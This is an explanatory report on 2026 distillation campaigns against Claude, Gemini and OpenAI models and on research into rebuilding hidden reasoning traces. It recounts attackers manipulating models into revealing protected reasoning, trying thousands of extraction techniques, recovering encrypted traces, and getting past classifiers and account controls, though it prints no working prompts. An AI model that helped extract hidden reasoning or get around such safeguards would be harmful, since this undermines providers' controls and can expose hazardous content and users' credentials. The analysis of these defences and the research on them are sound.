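Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported a smaller campaign on 12 February in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Someone sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts designed to make it show its full reasoning instead of a summary. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk", which leaves open whether any traces got out.

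Google did not name any companies but said such attempts came from private companies and researchers all over the world, so its account focuses much less on China than Anthropic's does. A year earlier, Muennighoff and colleagues had openly collected more than half that number of traces from Gemini for s1. By 2026 Google was calling unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft.

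### Reasoning written on request

The companies wanted several kinds of material from Claude, each useful to a copier in a different way. In the February case, DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning that could have led to an already completed answer. This reasoning is newly written, not Claude's hidden trace, and may leave out the wrong turns a real trace would contain. It could still be useful for training if the steps follow sensibly. But it is very weak evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude, because Claude composed it to fit an instruction.

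Later campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. Alibaba had Claude write its reasoning into the visible response and turned the results into fine-tuning examples for three versions of Qwen. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden traces from the encrypted copies that Anthropic's API returns. One company, which Anthropic doesn't name, first sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

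Only the recovered traces in these cases might show something of Anthropic's training method in Claude's own words. Anthropic says the companies used them to train models, and doesn't report anyone studying them to learn how Claude was trained. Zhipu sent captured traces back through Claude to be cleaned up, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. Cleaning makes traces better training text, but it could also remove the odd habits that someone studying Claude's training would look for.

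### Grades as a reward signal

DeepSeek also gave Claude answers to grade against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Anthropic says this turned Claude into a reward model for reinforcement learning. A model can learn from grades alone, without copying any of the grader's sentences.

Suppose a company wants its model to write better messages to customers. It asks the model to tell a customer that a parcel will arrive on Friday instead of Wednesday. The rubric gives two points for stating the new day, and one each for giving a reason, apologizing and staying under 50 words. The model writes four drafts and Claude grades them. The last column gives each draft's advantage, calculated with the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

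| Draft | Grade | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with the new day, a reason and an apology | 5 | +1.41 |
| Too long, with the new day and an apology but no reason | 3 | 0 |
| Short, with the new day but no reason or apology | 3 | 0 |
| Too long, with an apology but no new day or reason | 1 | −1.41 |

Training then favours the first draft and discourages the last. After many such tasks, the model will usually give the new day and keep the message short. The model wrote all the text it learned from, and Claude contributed only numbers.

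A grader can only choose among outputs the model already produces. If none of the four drafts had given the new day, the model could not have learned from the grades to include it. When the copier supplies the rubric, the grades also contain no information about how Anthropic rewarded Claude.

Grading requests aren't proof of RL either, because DeepSeek also uses other companies' models as judges when it tests its own. Anthropic could distinguish RL from testing if it saw successive versions of one model answering the same questions in groups, but it hasn't said whether it saw this.

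Companies can also use grades to choose training examples. According to the September report, Zhipu sent hacking challenges to another US company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the responses. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, but gave up because of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

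Anthropic says that some copiers want "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for RL. Each programming task needs a problem, files to work on and tests that show whether the solution works. Once Claude has written these, the copiers can train on them without contacting Claude again. If their model makes 16 attempts at each of 20,000 tasks, their own computers score all 320,000 attempts.

Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, while Xiaomi had it rebuild developers' working environments from records of their sessions. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its own RL environments and advance its research on model architecture. All three used Claude for engineering work, and new tasks that Claude writes on request don't reveal which tasks Anthropic used to train it.

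Lambert thinks the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset is now often finding suitable prompts, especially ones that come with a carefully designed environment for later RL. If so, a few thousand good tasks could be more useful than millions of answers to easy questions.

### Tool use and coding sessions

Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted records of Claude working as an agent. Several companies got such records by using their own customers' requests.

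According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers Claude's responses. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered customers with its own models, but saved their sessions and replayed them through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service behind a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges for training, because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

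The forwarded sessions contained private material, including internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The forwarding also makes it harder to judge Moonshot's models because, as the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) pointed out, anyone who rated a forwarded answer was rating Claude. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running published weights privately, but can't rule it out when testing an online service.

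Forwarding also makes the exchange counts harder to interpret, because a request forwarded only to answer a customer isn't training data. This may not matter much for Moonshot, which forwarded about 30,000 requests a day in the period Anthropic describes, compared with an average of 250,000 exchanges a day overall.

### Could 150,000 exchanges matter?

Lambert responded to the February announcement in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on its next model and thought the exchanges probably came from a small team running an experiment. He also doubted that Claude had graded answers during a live RL run, because the requests were spread over so many accounts.

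DeepSeek's published figures support him on that point. If Claude had graded every attempt in the company's RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 150,000 grades would have covered fewer than 300 of the more than 10,000 steps. But a company can use grades to train its own reward model, which can then score any number of attempts. DeepSeek built one for R1 from about 264,000 judgments, so 150,000 grades would be a substantial supply for that purpose.

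If all 150,000 exchanges were reasoning traces, they would equal about a fifth of the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A thousand traces were enough to transform s1, but that model, unlike DeepSeek's, had not yet learned to reason at length. Anthropic doesn't say how the exchanges were divided between reasoning, grading and censorship, so while "negligible" is a reasonable guess about their effect on the finished model, it may understate their effect on one part of its training.

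Lambert took the other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. His estimate depends heavily on the assumed exchange length. At the average length of DeepSeek's examples for R1, the total would be about 88 billion tokens, still more than four times Olmo 3's.

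On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total at least 1.5 trillion tokens, or 75 times Olmo 3's dataset. Alibaba probably did not train Qwen to imitate all of that. It may have discarded most of the exchanges, or used many of them for research and engineering. Long agent sessions would also inflate the count, because the software sends Claude a new request after every action, usually with the earlier conversation attached.

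Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because Guha and colleagues got large gains from 1.2 million examples. Their result also suggests that Alibaba gained much less from its last hundred million exchanges than from its first few million.

The volume of outputs collected is a poor measure of their quality. Lambert notes that training on a new teacher's outputs can make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself. In the summer, he argued more broadly in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on a teacher's text is only the start of a long process, and that RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. Another model's text can't replace the attempts that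 a model has to make in RL, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. Using Claude to grade the attempts would solve part of this problem, but he considers such graders unreliable and the strongest models too expensive for the job. He wrote this before the September report, when the known number of grading requests was very small.

### Ordinary practice and commercial interest

Developers outside China also commonly train on text from other people's models. Lambert says that all such training is arguably distillation, and recalls that American academics and small developers used to worry about breaking the terms of service. That worry faded in 2024, and no company acted against the smaller developers. Yam News reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that the company also uses distillation to improve its models. Fortune (2026) described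 the February dispute as partly about how to distinguish fraud from standard practice.

Anthropic sensibly limits its objection to covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, which usually relies on fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. The fraud would be objectionable even if the copied text improved no one's model. The accusation is therefore mainly about how the companies got access. Much of what they did with the outputs would be routine if the outputs had come from their own models.

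Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. Chinese companies sell competing models, often for less, and Klein told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation helps them do so. The February announcement also argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already supported. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and should not count as evidence that the restrictions have failed. Just Security likewise concluded that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Counts of exchanges can't establish how much of the progress came from copying. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison for these companies.

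Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI companies in 2026, argued in the newsletter Interconnected that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled because they couldn't buy good training data in China, while companies like Alibaba and Xiaomi had plenty from their other businesses. He concluded that cutting off distillation would be only a temporary setback. Anthropic's later accusations count against part of this theory, because the largest campaign it reported was Alibaba's. A company with plenty of customer data may still want examples of a stronger model's reasoning.

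### The White House memo and China's replies

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. The number of accounts is close to Anthropic's figure, so the memo may not be independent confirmation.

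Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He was concerned that they could seem to match it on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers could strip out security protections, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The administration promised to share intelligence with US companies and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

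China's government rejects the accusations. After the joint advisory in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state newspaper Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry's description of distillation is a fair answer to objections to the technique itself, but it doesn't address the charge of using fake accounts.

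The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond to Global Times in June. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek did not reply to questions sent outside working hours. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot later that month, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Moonshot had been more forthcoming in July, after it released Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own architecture, National Business Daily (2026) reported. The newspaper added that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the release, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July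 and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also complained that Kratsios had offered no evidence.

Xia's dates are slightly wrong, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later under a US export-control order. That still left little time to collect Fable's outputs and train on them, and Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. In its September report, Anthropic says Moonshot targeted its Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. So the public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs is much stronger for Opus than for Fable. That evidence is also compatible with Huang's denial, since a company can train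 on another model's reasoning without its own model being a copy.

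## The July 2026 campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning

Outsiders have tried to collect hidden traces in bulk from OpenAI's models as well as from Claude. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the company's name for hidden traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives two reasons to guard the traces: they can contain information that the model left out of its answer, and they can help others reproduce its abilities. The definition of protected reasoning doesn't mention that a reader might also learn how OpenAI trained the model.

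The first activity dates from 1 July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that activity stayed low and grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of the same kind from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. It also found similar requests from a wider group of over 15,000 users. Johnson writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to that figure by 28 July, but the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reports that OpenAI found them by investigating further. If IT Home is right, the larger number may partly reflect a longer search rather than a sudden rush of new accounts.

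This campaign was tiny compared with those against Claude. Each user sent about four requests over the two busiest days, and at the average rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, all 16,000 requests would have taken about 15 minutes. But a copier may not need many full traces, since 1,000 were enough for s1. The 16,000 figure doesn't show how many traces the operators obtained, because it counts attempts, not successes, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) points out.

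The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning as readable text. OpenAI says they didn't break its encryption, get into a database or reach other users' stored conversations. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden traces from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their systems to prevent this. Outside researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI after the company had stopped the July campaign, so OpenAI may have blocked the accounts before fixing the fault they used.

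### The link to Moonshot

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but says it doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. The campaign totals, including the count of 15,000 users, may therefore include people and activity unrelated to Moonshot.

Johnson notes that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for the attribution and doesn't explain how the company reached it. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI matched accounts to named employees, followed payments, or inferred it from the timing. OpenAI declined to tell CyberScoop more, "for security reasons". Anthropic didn't release its records in February either, but it did list the kinds of evidence behind its accusations.

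Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden traces, which makes OpenAI's accusation more plausible, since a company that did this to one rival might well try it on another. But the two accusations may not be independent, because OpenAI shared information about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic says other companies' observations helped with some of its attributions. OpenAI and Anthropic also both compete with Moonshot.

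CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply. Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin gave his denial on 21 July, before the campaign peaked and more than two months before OpenAI's announcement. He was addressing how the company had built Kimi K3, not whether anyone had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models.

### What the recovered traces contain

Panfilov and colleagues write that competitors value hidden traces partly because the traces can expose a developer's training techniques. The material they recovered allows a limited check on that claim.

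An investigator would first need to know whether the recovered text is the real trace. To check this, Panfilov and colleagues had models solve 120 programming problems and compared the number of tokens in each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported for billing. The two numbers were close for most problems, so the recovered text is unlikely to be a summary or an invention, but the researchers say they can't guarantee that it matches the real trace exactly.

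Someone copying the model can tolerate that uncertainty, because Li and colleagues' student model learned nearly as well from traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random. The uncertainty matters more to someone studying the training method, because the clues are often small details of wording, such as a mention of a grader or a recurring phrase, and changing a few words would barely affect the token count.

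The recovered traces are also more detailed than the summaries that providers show. The summaries omit steps, and a different model writes them. Their tidy structure or friendly tone may therefore come from the summariser, so an outsider who looked for signs of training in thousands of summaries could end up describing the wrong model.

One published example is a trace recovered from Claude Opus 4.8. The problem is to find the lowest possible energy of four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, where photons can hop between neighbouring cavities but no two can occupy the same one. Opus restates the problem, writes "We need ground state energy", and names a standard mathematical method for turning the photons into particles that are easier to handle. It then notes a complication that depends on whether the number of photons is odd or even.

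The style is terse, and Opus omits "the" before "ground state energy". One explanation is that Anthropic rewarded correct answers regardless of how readable the reasoning was. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero that way, and it also tends to write "we". But physicists write notes like this too, and Opus could have picked up the habit from pretraining or from example traces. Garbled passages would be even harder to interpret. They could mean that the developer's reward ignored readability, as it did when R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, or that the recovery introduced errors.

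Opus also names its method before doing any calculation. This suggests it had met similar problems, which is unsurprising because the method is in physics textbooks. A trace that began with the final answer would be more revealing. The answer here is about $4\omega - 4.49J$, where $\omega$ is the energy of a photon in a cavity and $J$ measures how readily it hops. A model that wrote this down first and then filled in the steps had probably seen the problem with its solution. Even then, a reader couldn't tell whether the solution came from a web page in the pretraining data or from a problem the developer had used for RL.

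Some traces contained hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its visible answer. This is a good reason to keep traces away from some readers, but it is weak evidence that the developer trained only the answers to be safe, as OpenAI said in 2024 that it had to do. DeepSeek rewarded harmlessness in R1's traces too, and showing them still lowered R1's safety scores. A model may also have to think through a dangerous request to recognise that it should refuse.

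The researchers learned much more about users than about training. Developers often post records of their sessions online without knowing what the encrypted reasoning in them contains. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 pieces of this reasoning from public repositories and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. The credentials from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory rather than from anything the user had typed.

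Those cases show how traces can mislead anyone looking for signs of training. A private email address that appears in a trace but not in the question may come from information the service stored about the user and supplied to the model out of sight, even if it looks memorised from training data. An investigator would need to see everything the model received before drawing a conclusion, and a leaked trace usually comes without that record.

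### Claude's reasoning beside Kimi K3's

If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning, K3 might reason like Claude. Panfilov and colleagues compared recovered Opus traces with the reasoning of K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In one example, they gave K3 the photon problem and the opening sentence of Opus's trace, and K3 continued from there.

In K3's trace, the shared sentence is followed by a mistaken claim that each link between cavities appears twice in the formula for the energy, which would double the hopping strength to $2J$. The two terms actually describe hops in opposite directions along the same link. Left uncorrected, the mistake would change the $4.49J$ in the answer to $8.99J$. The published part of Opus's trace contains no similar mistake.

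The two models' visible answers were much more alike. Both began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", and their first two sentences were identical except for punctuation and the order of two adjectives.

The match is striking, but several things could have produced it. Most of the shared words are ordinary vocabulary for the problem, and some were already in the sentence that the researchers gave K3. It is also a single example. To judge it, we would want to know how often other models, given the same start, produce an answer as close to Opus's. A model released before Opus 4.8 would make a good control, because its developer can't have trained it on Opus 4.8's text. If such models matched Opus nearly as often, the resemblance would be little evidence that K3 was trained on Opus's text.

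Suppose K3 turned out to be much closer to Claude than the controls were. Its developer might have trained it on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, but Claude's text could also have reached K3 through the web or a data supplier, as OpenAI's text could have reached R1. The resemblance in this example is also in the visible answer, which any customer can read, so it gives no sign that K3 learned from Claude's *hidden* reasoning. Stronger evidence of that would be a habit that appears in Opus's recovered traces and in K3's reasoning but is rare in Claude's answers, in its summaries and in other models.

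### What the dispute over Kimi K3 is about

On 22 July, before any of this work appeared, Kratsios of the White House alleged "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" by Moonshot and described the practice as stealing US technology. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist" of American intellectual property, as Shen reported. China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

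Some of the AI researchers who objected to Kratsios's statement argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation can't be theft of intellectual property. This objection is to the word "theft" and doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, or whether it broke Anthropic's terms or used false accounts to get them.

Moonshot responded by pointing to its engineering. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of models' web-interface code. Lin (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, reports that Huang credited the improvement to three of the company's own inventions. The first is a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The second is a cheaper form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. Huang said that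 it allows a context window ten times longer for ten times the training cost. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its computation would grow a hundredfold. The third is "attention residuals", a change to how the model's layers pass information to one another.

All three could be real advances without settling the argument, because they concern how the model is built and how efficiently it learns. A better optimiser works equally well on examples written by people, by Kimi or by Claude. To answer the accusation directly, Moonshot would have to account for the text it used in fine-tuning and the graders it used in RL.

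The accusation that K3 came from Fable 5 in particular remains the weakest part of the American case. There was little time between the two releases, and Panfilov and colleagues found that Fable 5's hidden traces were better protected than those of the other Claude models they tested. Moonshot could still have collected Fable 5's answers.

The July campaign targeting OpenAI adds almost nothing to the case against K3. It peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so the traces sought on the two peak days can't have helped train K3. The small amount of activity in early July came before the launch, but by then Moonshot must have been close to finishing the model. If people at Moonshot were behind the campaign, its results would show up in a later Kimi model, if anywhere.

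### OpenAI's tests in November

On 20 November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes the company's defences and how well they did in its own tests. The tests compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker. They saw only what an outside customer would see and adapted their approach to the responses. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the average success rates.

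| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning on the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Extraction became 270 times less successful for earlier questions and about 25 times less successful for the current one. Both the model and the defences around it are new, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the model. OpenAI has also started to apply some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra.

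The easiest reasoning to extract from GPT-6 Astra was from earlier questions, but with GPT-6.2 Astra it is the reasoning for the current question, so 0.9% is the more useful measure of the remaining vulnerability. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, collecting $n$ traces takes about $n/p$ attempts. Collecting 1,000 traces, the number used to train s1, would take roughly 1,900 attempts at a 54.0% success rate, 111,000 at 0.9% and 500,000 at 0.2%.

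A low success rate per attempt protects a model only if the provider also notices the attempts and closes the accounts. A small team would find 111,000 attempts expensive and conspicuous, but by Anthropic's figures, Alibaba sent Claude that many requests in under two hours. A single attempt in OpenAI's tests may involve several requests, however. Some techniques may also work reliably even when the average success rate is low, like those that the unnamed company in Anthropic's September report found by trial and error. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and it advises other developers to record every successful attack and retest it whenever they update their defences.

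Anthropic has published a different measure, the change in the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform. It announced on 12 October that new classifiers, models that screen requests, had cut this amount by a factor of between 10 and more than 100. The figure comes from real traffic rather than a test, but it includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects. The company also said that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's post gives no such figure, so outsiders can't judge how much the defenses behind its lower success rates affect honest customers.

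One known drawback is that software that shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation can make OpenAI's newer models lose their later reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives a worse answer. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the software developer O'Shei (2026) objects to the secrecy itself. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that a trace, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions.

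Like Anthropic, OpenAI defends hiding its models' reasoning on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. It reports that student models trained on full traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. On the day it published these results, OpenAI introduced new usage policies that expressly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ban is broad enough to cover experiments like Panfilov and colleagues', unless OpenAI gives permission.

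## Training on answers and summaries when the trace is hidden

OpenAI reports that fewer than 1% of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its newest model succeed. But someone copying the model may not need the hidden text, because customers still receive the answer and often a summary of the reasoning. A second model can use these to write a plausible trace. In 2026, three research groups trained student models on traces rebuilt this way.

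### Traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used the publicly readable traces of DeepSeek's R1 to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reconstruct a reasoning trace from a question, an answer and a summary. They then gave this model the answers and summaries that GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, had returned for 10,000 questions, and trained student models on the traces this model generated. They repeated the experiment with traces from a much weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

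The table gives the students' scores in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench consists of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from Indian university entrance exams.

| Training text | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
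| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| Rebuilt traces, rebuilder trained on R1 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Rebuilt traces, rebuilder trained on the weak model | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 |

Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on rebuilt traces, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. But training on answers had lowered Qwen's score, and the rebuilt traces improved on the untrained model by only 4.8 points. R1's own traces, which were produced without GPT-5.4 mini, brought Qwen to 72.2%, and Llama learned more from them than from the rebuilt ones. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a copier who could already read R1's traces had little to gain from rebuilding GPT-5.4 mini's.

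The test with the weaker source better matches the situation of a company that wants to copy a model stronger than any whose traces it can read. Training Qwen directly on the weak model's traces lowered its MATH500 score to 63.2%. When the same traces served only to train the rebuilder, Qwen scored 73.2%, and its JEEBench score rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Most of that difference must have come from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. However, Llama's MATH500 score barely changed, and neither student got better at programming.

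The summaries were poor training text but useful for rebuilding the traces. When the researchers withheld them and rebuilt the traces from answers alone, Qwen scored 71.8% on MATH500, no better than with R1's own traces. In an example from the paper, GPT-5.4 mini's summary outlines a plan to compute one vector, then another, and then set up a proportion, but it contains no calculation. A student trained on such text probably learns to describe the work instead of doing it, while a model rebuilding the trace can use the summary as an outline.

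Lambert argued in August that a teacher's output would be very hard to train on without reasoning tokens taken directly from the model. The answer-only scores support his argument, but rebuilding the traces partly gets around the difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4 mini at only $173. In a separate series of runs, increasing the number of requests from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

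A rebuilt trace can be good training text even if it is not an accurate record of the original. The researchers rebuilt R1's traces and compared them with the real ones. With the weak model as its source, the rebuilder wrote traces about 81% as long as R1's, and they scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of words shared with the originals. The trace it wrote for GPT-5.4 mini begins "Okay, let's see" and later uses "Wait" to introduce a check, much as R1's traces do. Anyone who studied that text for signs of OpenAI's training method would mostly be studying DeepSeek's. So hiding the trace does more to conceal how a model was trained than to keep others from copying its abilities.

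### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models straight after fine-tuning, but a company copying a rival would probably follow it with RL. In September, Javaheri and colleagues published experiments that included this step. They trained small base models on the same mathematics questions using distillation, RL, or distillation followed by RL. The table gives average scores on three sets of mathematics problems.

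| Student | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

The combination scored highest every time. It beat RL alone by more than 6 points for Gemma and Llama, but by at most 1.3 points for the Qwen models, a difference that could be due to chance.

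RL also beat distillation for all five students, whereas DeepSeek had found the opposite by a wide margin. The teachers explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's students learned from R1, while most of these five learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself gone through RL on similar problems. The tests also allowed only 2,048 tokens per response, fewer than half the average length of DeepSeek's training examples. When a 7-billion-parameter student learned instead from Qwen3-14B, which reasons at greater length, its average score fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, with the largest drops on the harder problems. The token limit may have cut off its responses. These results are good evidence for using both methods, but weaker evidence that RL beats distillation from a strong teacher.

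The researchers found that one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learned more from distillation. This model usually solved problems by writing a Python program and then making up the program's output, because it couldn't run the code. The made-up output was often right, so RL rewarded and strengthened the habit. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. The habit came from the base model, but someone reading the RL-trained model's traces might have guessed that its developer had trained it to use Python.

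### Pass@1, pass@k and what RL adds

To explain why the two methods work well together, Javaheri and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a student solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%, but its pass@64 is 96%. A student that never solves the problem scores zero on both. Pass@k for large $k$ therefore gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve, even if it seldom gets them right.

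RL works only if the student sometimes succeeds. If the student makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, they all receive the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. At a 5% success rate, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one correct attempt. At 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred do. Once there are some correct attempts to reward, RL can make them much more common.

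In the experiments, RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at large $k$. Distillation let the student solve new problems given enough attempts, and RL then made it solve them more reliably.

The difference comes from what each kind of training penalises. The distillation loss is high when the teacher often writes something that the student would almost never write. The student therefore has to leave some probability on every method the teacher uses, including methods it can't yet carry out well, which leads to mistakes. In RL, the student learns from its own attempts and can earn a full reward with a single method that works. It tends to concentrate on the methods that already succeed, and it may never discover one it had almost no chance of trying.

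A copier can therefore use lower-quality traces. A rebuilt trace that gets the student to solve a problem one time in twenty provides most of what the copier needs from it, because RL can then raise the success rate.

### Rebuilt and full traces after RL

Javaheri and colleagues tested this first with an open teacher, so they could compare against its full traces. One model summarised the traces, and a small model without special reasoning training expanded the summaries back into traces. They then trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the full traces and another on the expanded ones. The student trained on expanded traces did worse before RL, but after RL the two scored nearly the same on the harder problems, and both beat a student trained with RL alone.

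They then used summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. To get full traces for comparison, they recovered the hidden reasoning of the Claude and GPT models with a method that Panfilov and colleagues had already disclosed to the companies. More than 99% of the recovered traces matched the lengths the providers had reported. After RL, student models trained on the rebuilt traces again did about as well as those trained on the full traces. Google had blocked the recovery method by then, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini.

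The useful information came from the summaries rather than from the small model that expanded them. When the researchers had that model write traces without any summaries, students trained on those traces did no better after RL than students that had skipped distillation.

Hiding the trace gave little protection in these experiments, but they were an easy case for the copier. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the problems were all mathematics. With its usual budget, Claude's median trace on the training questions was only 175 tokens long. A summary can keep nearly all of a trace that short, but not of one with tens of thousands of tokens. Even here, the rebuilt traces sometimes slightly hurt the student's performance on easy word problems, and a small gap between rebuilt and full traces appeared after a second round of distillation and RL.

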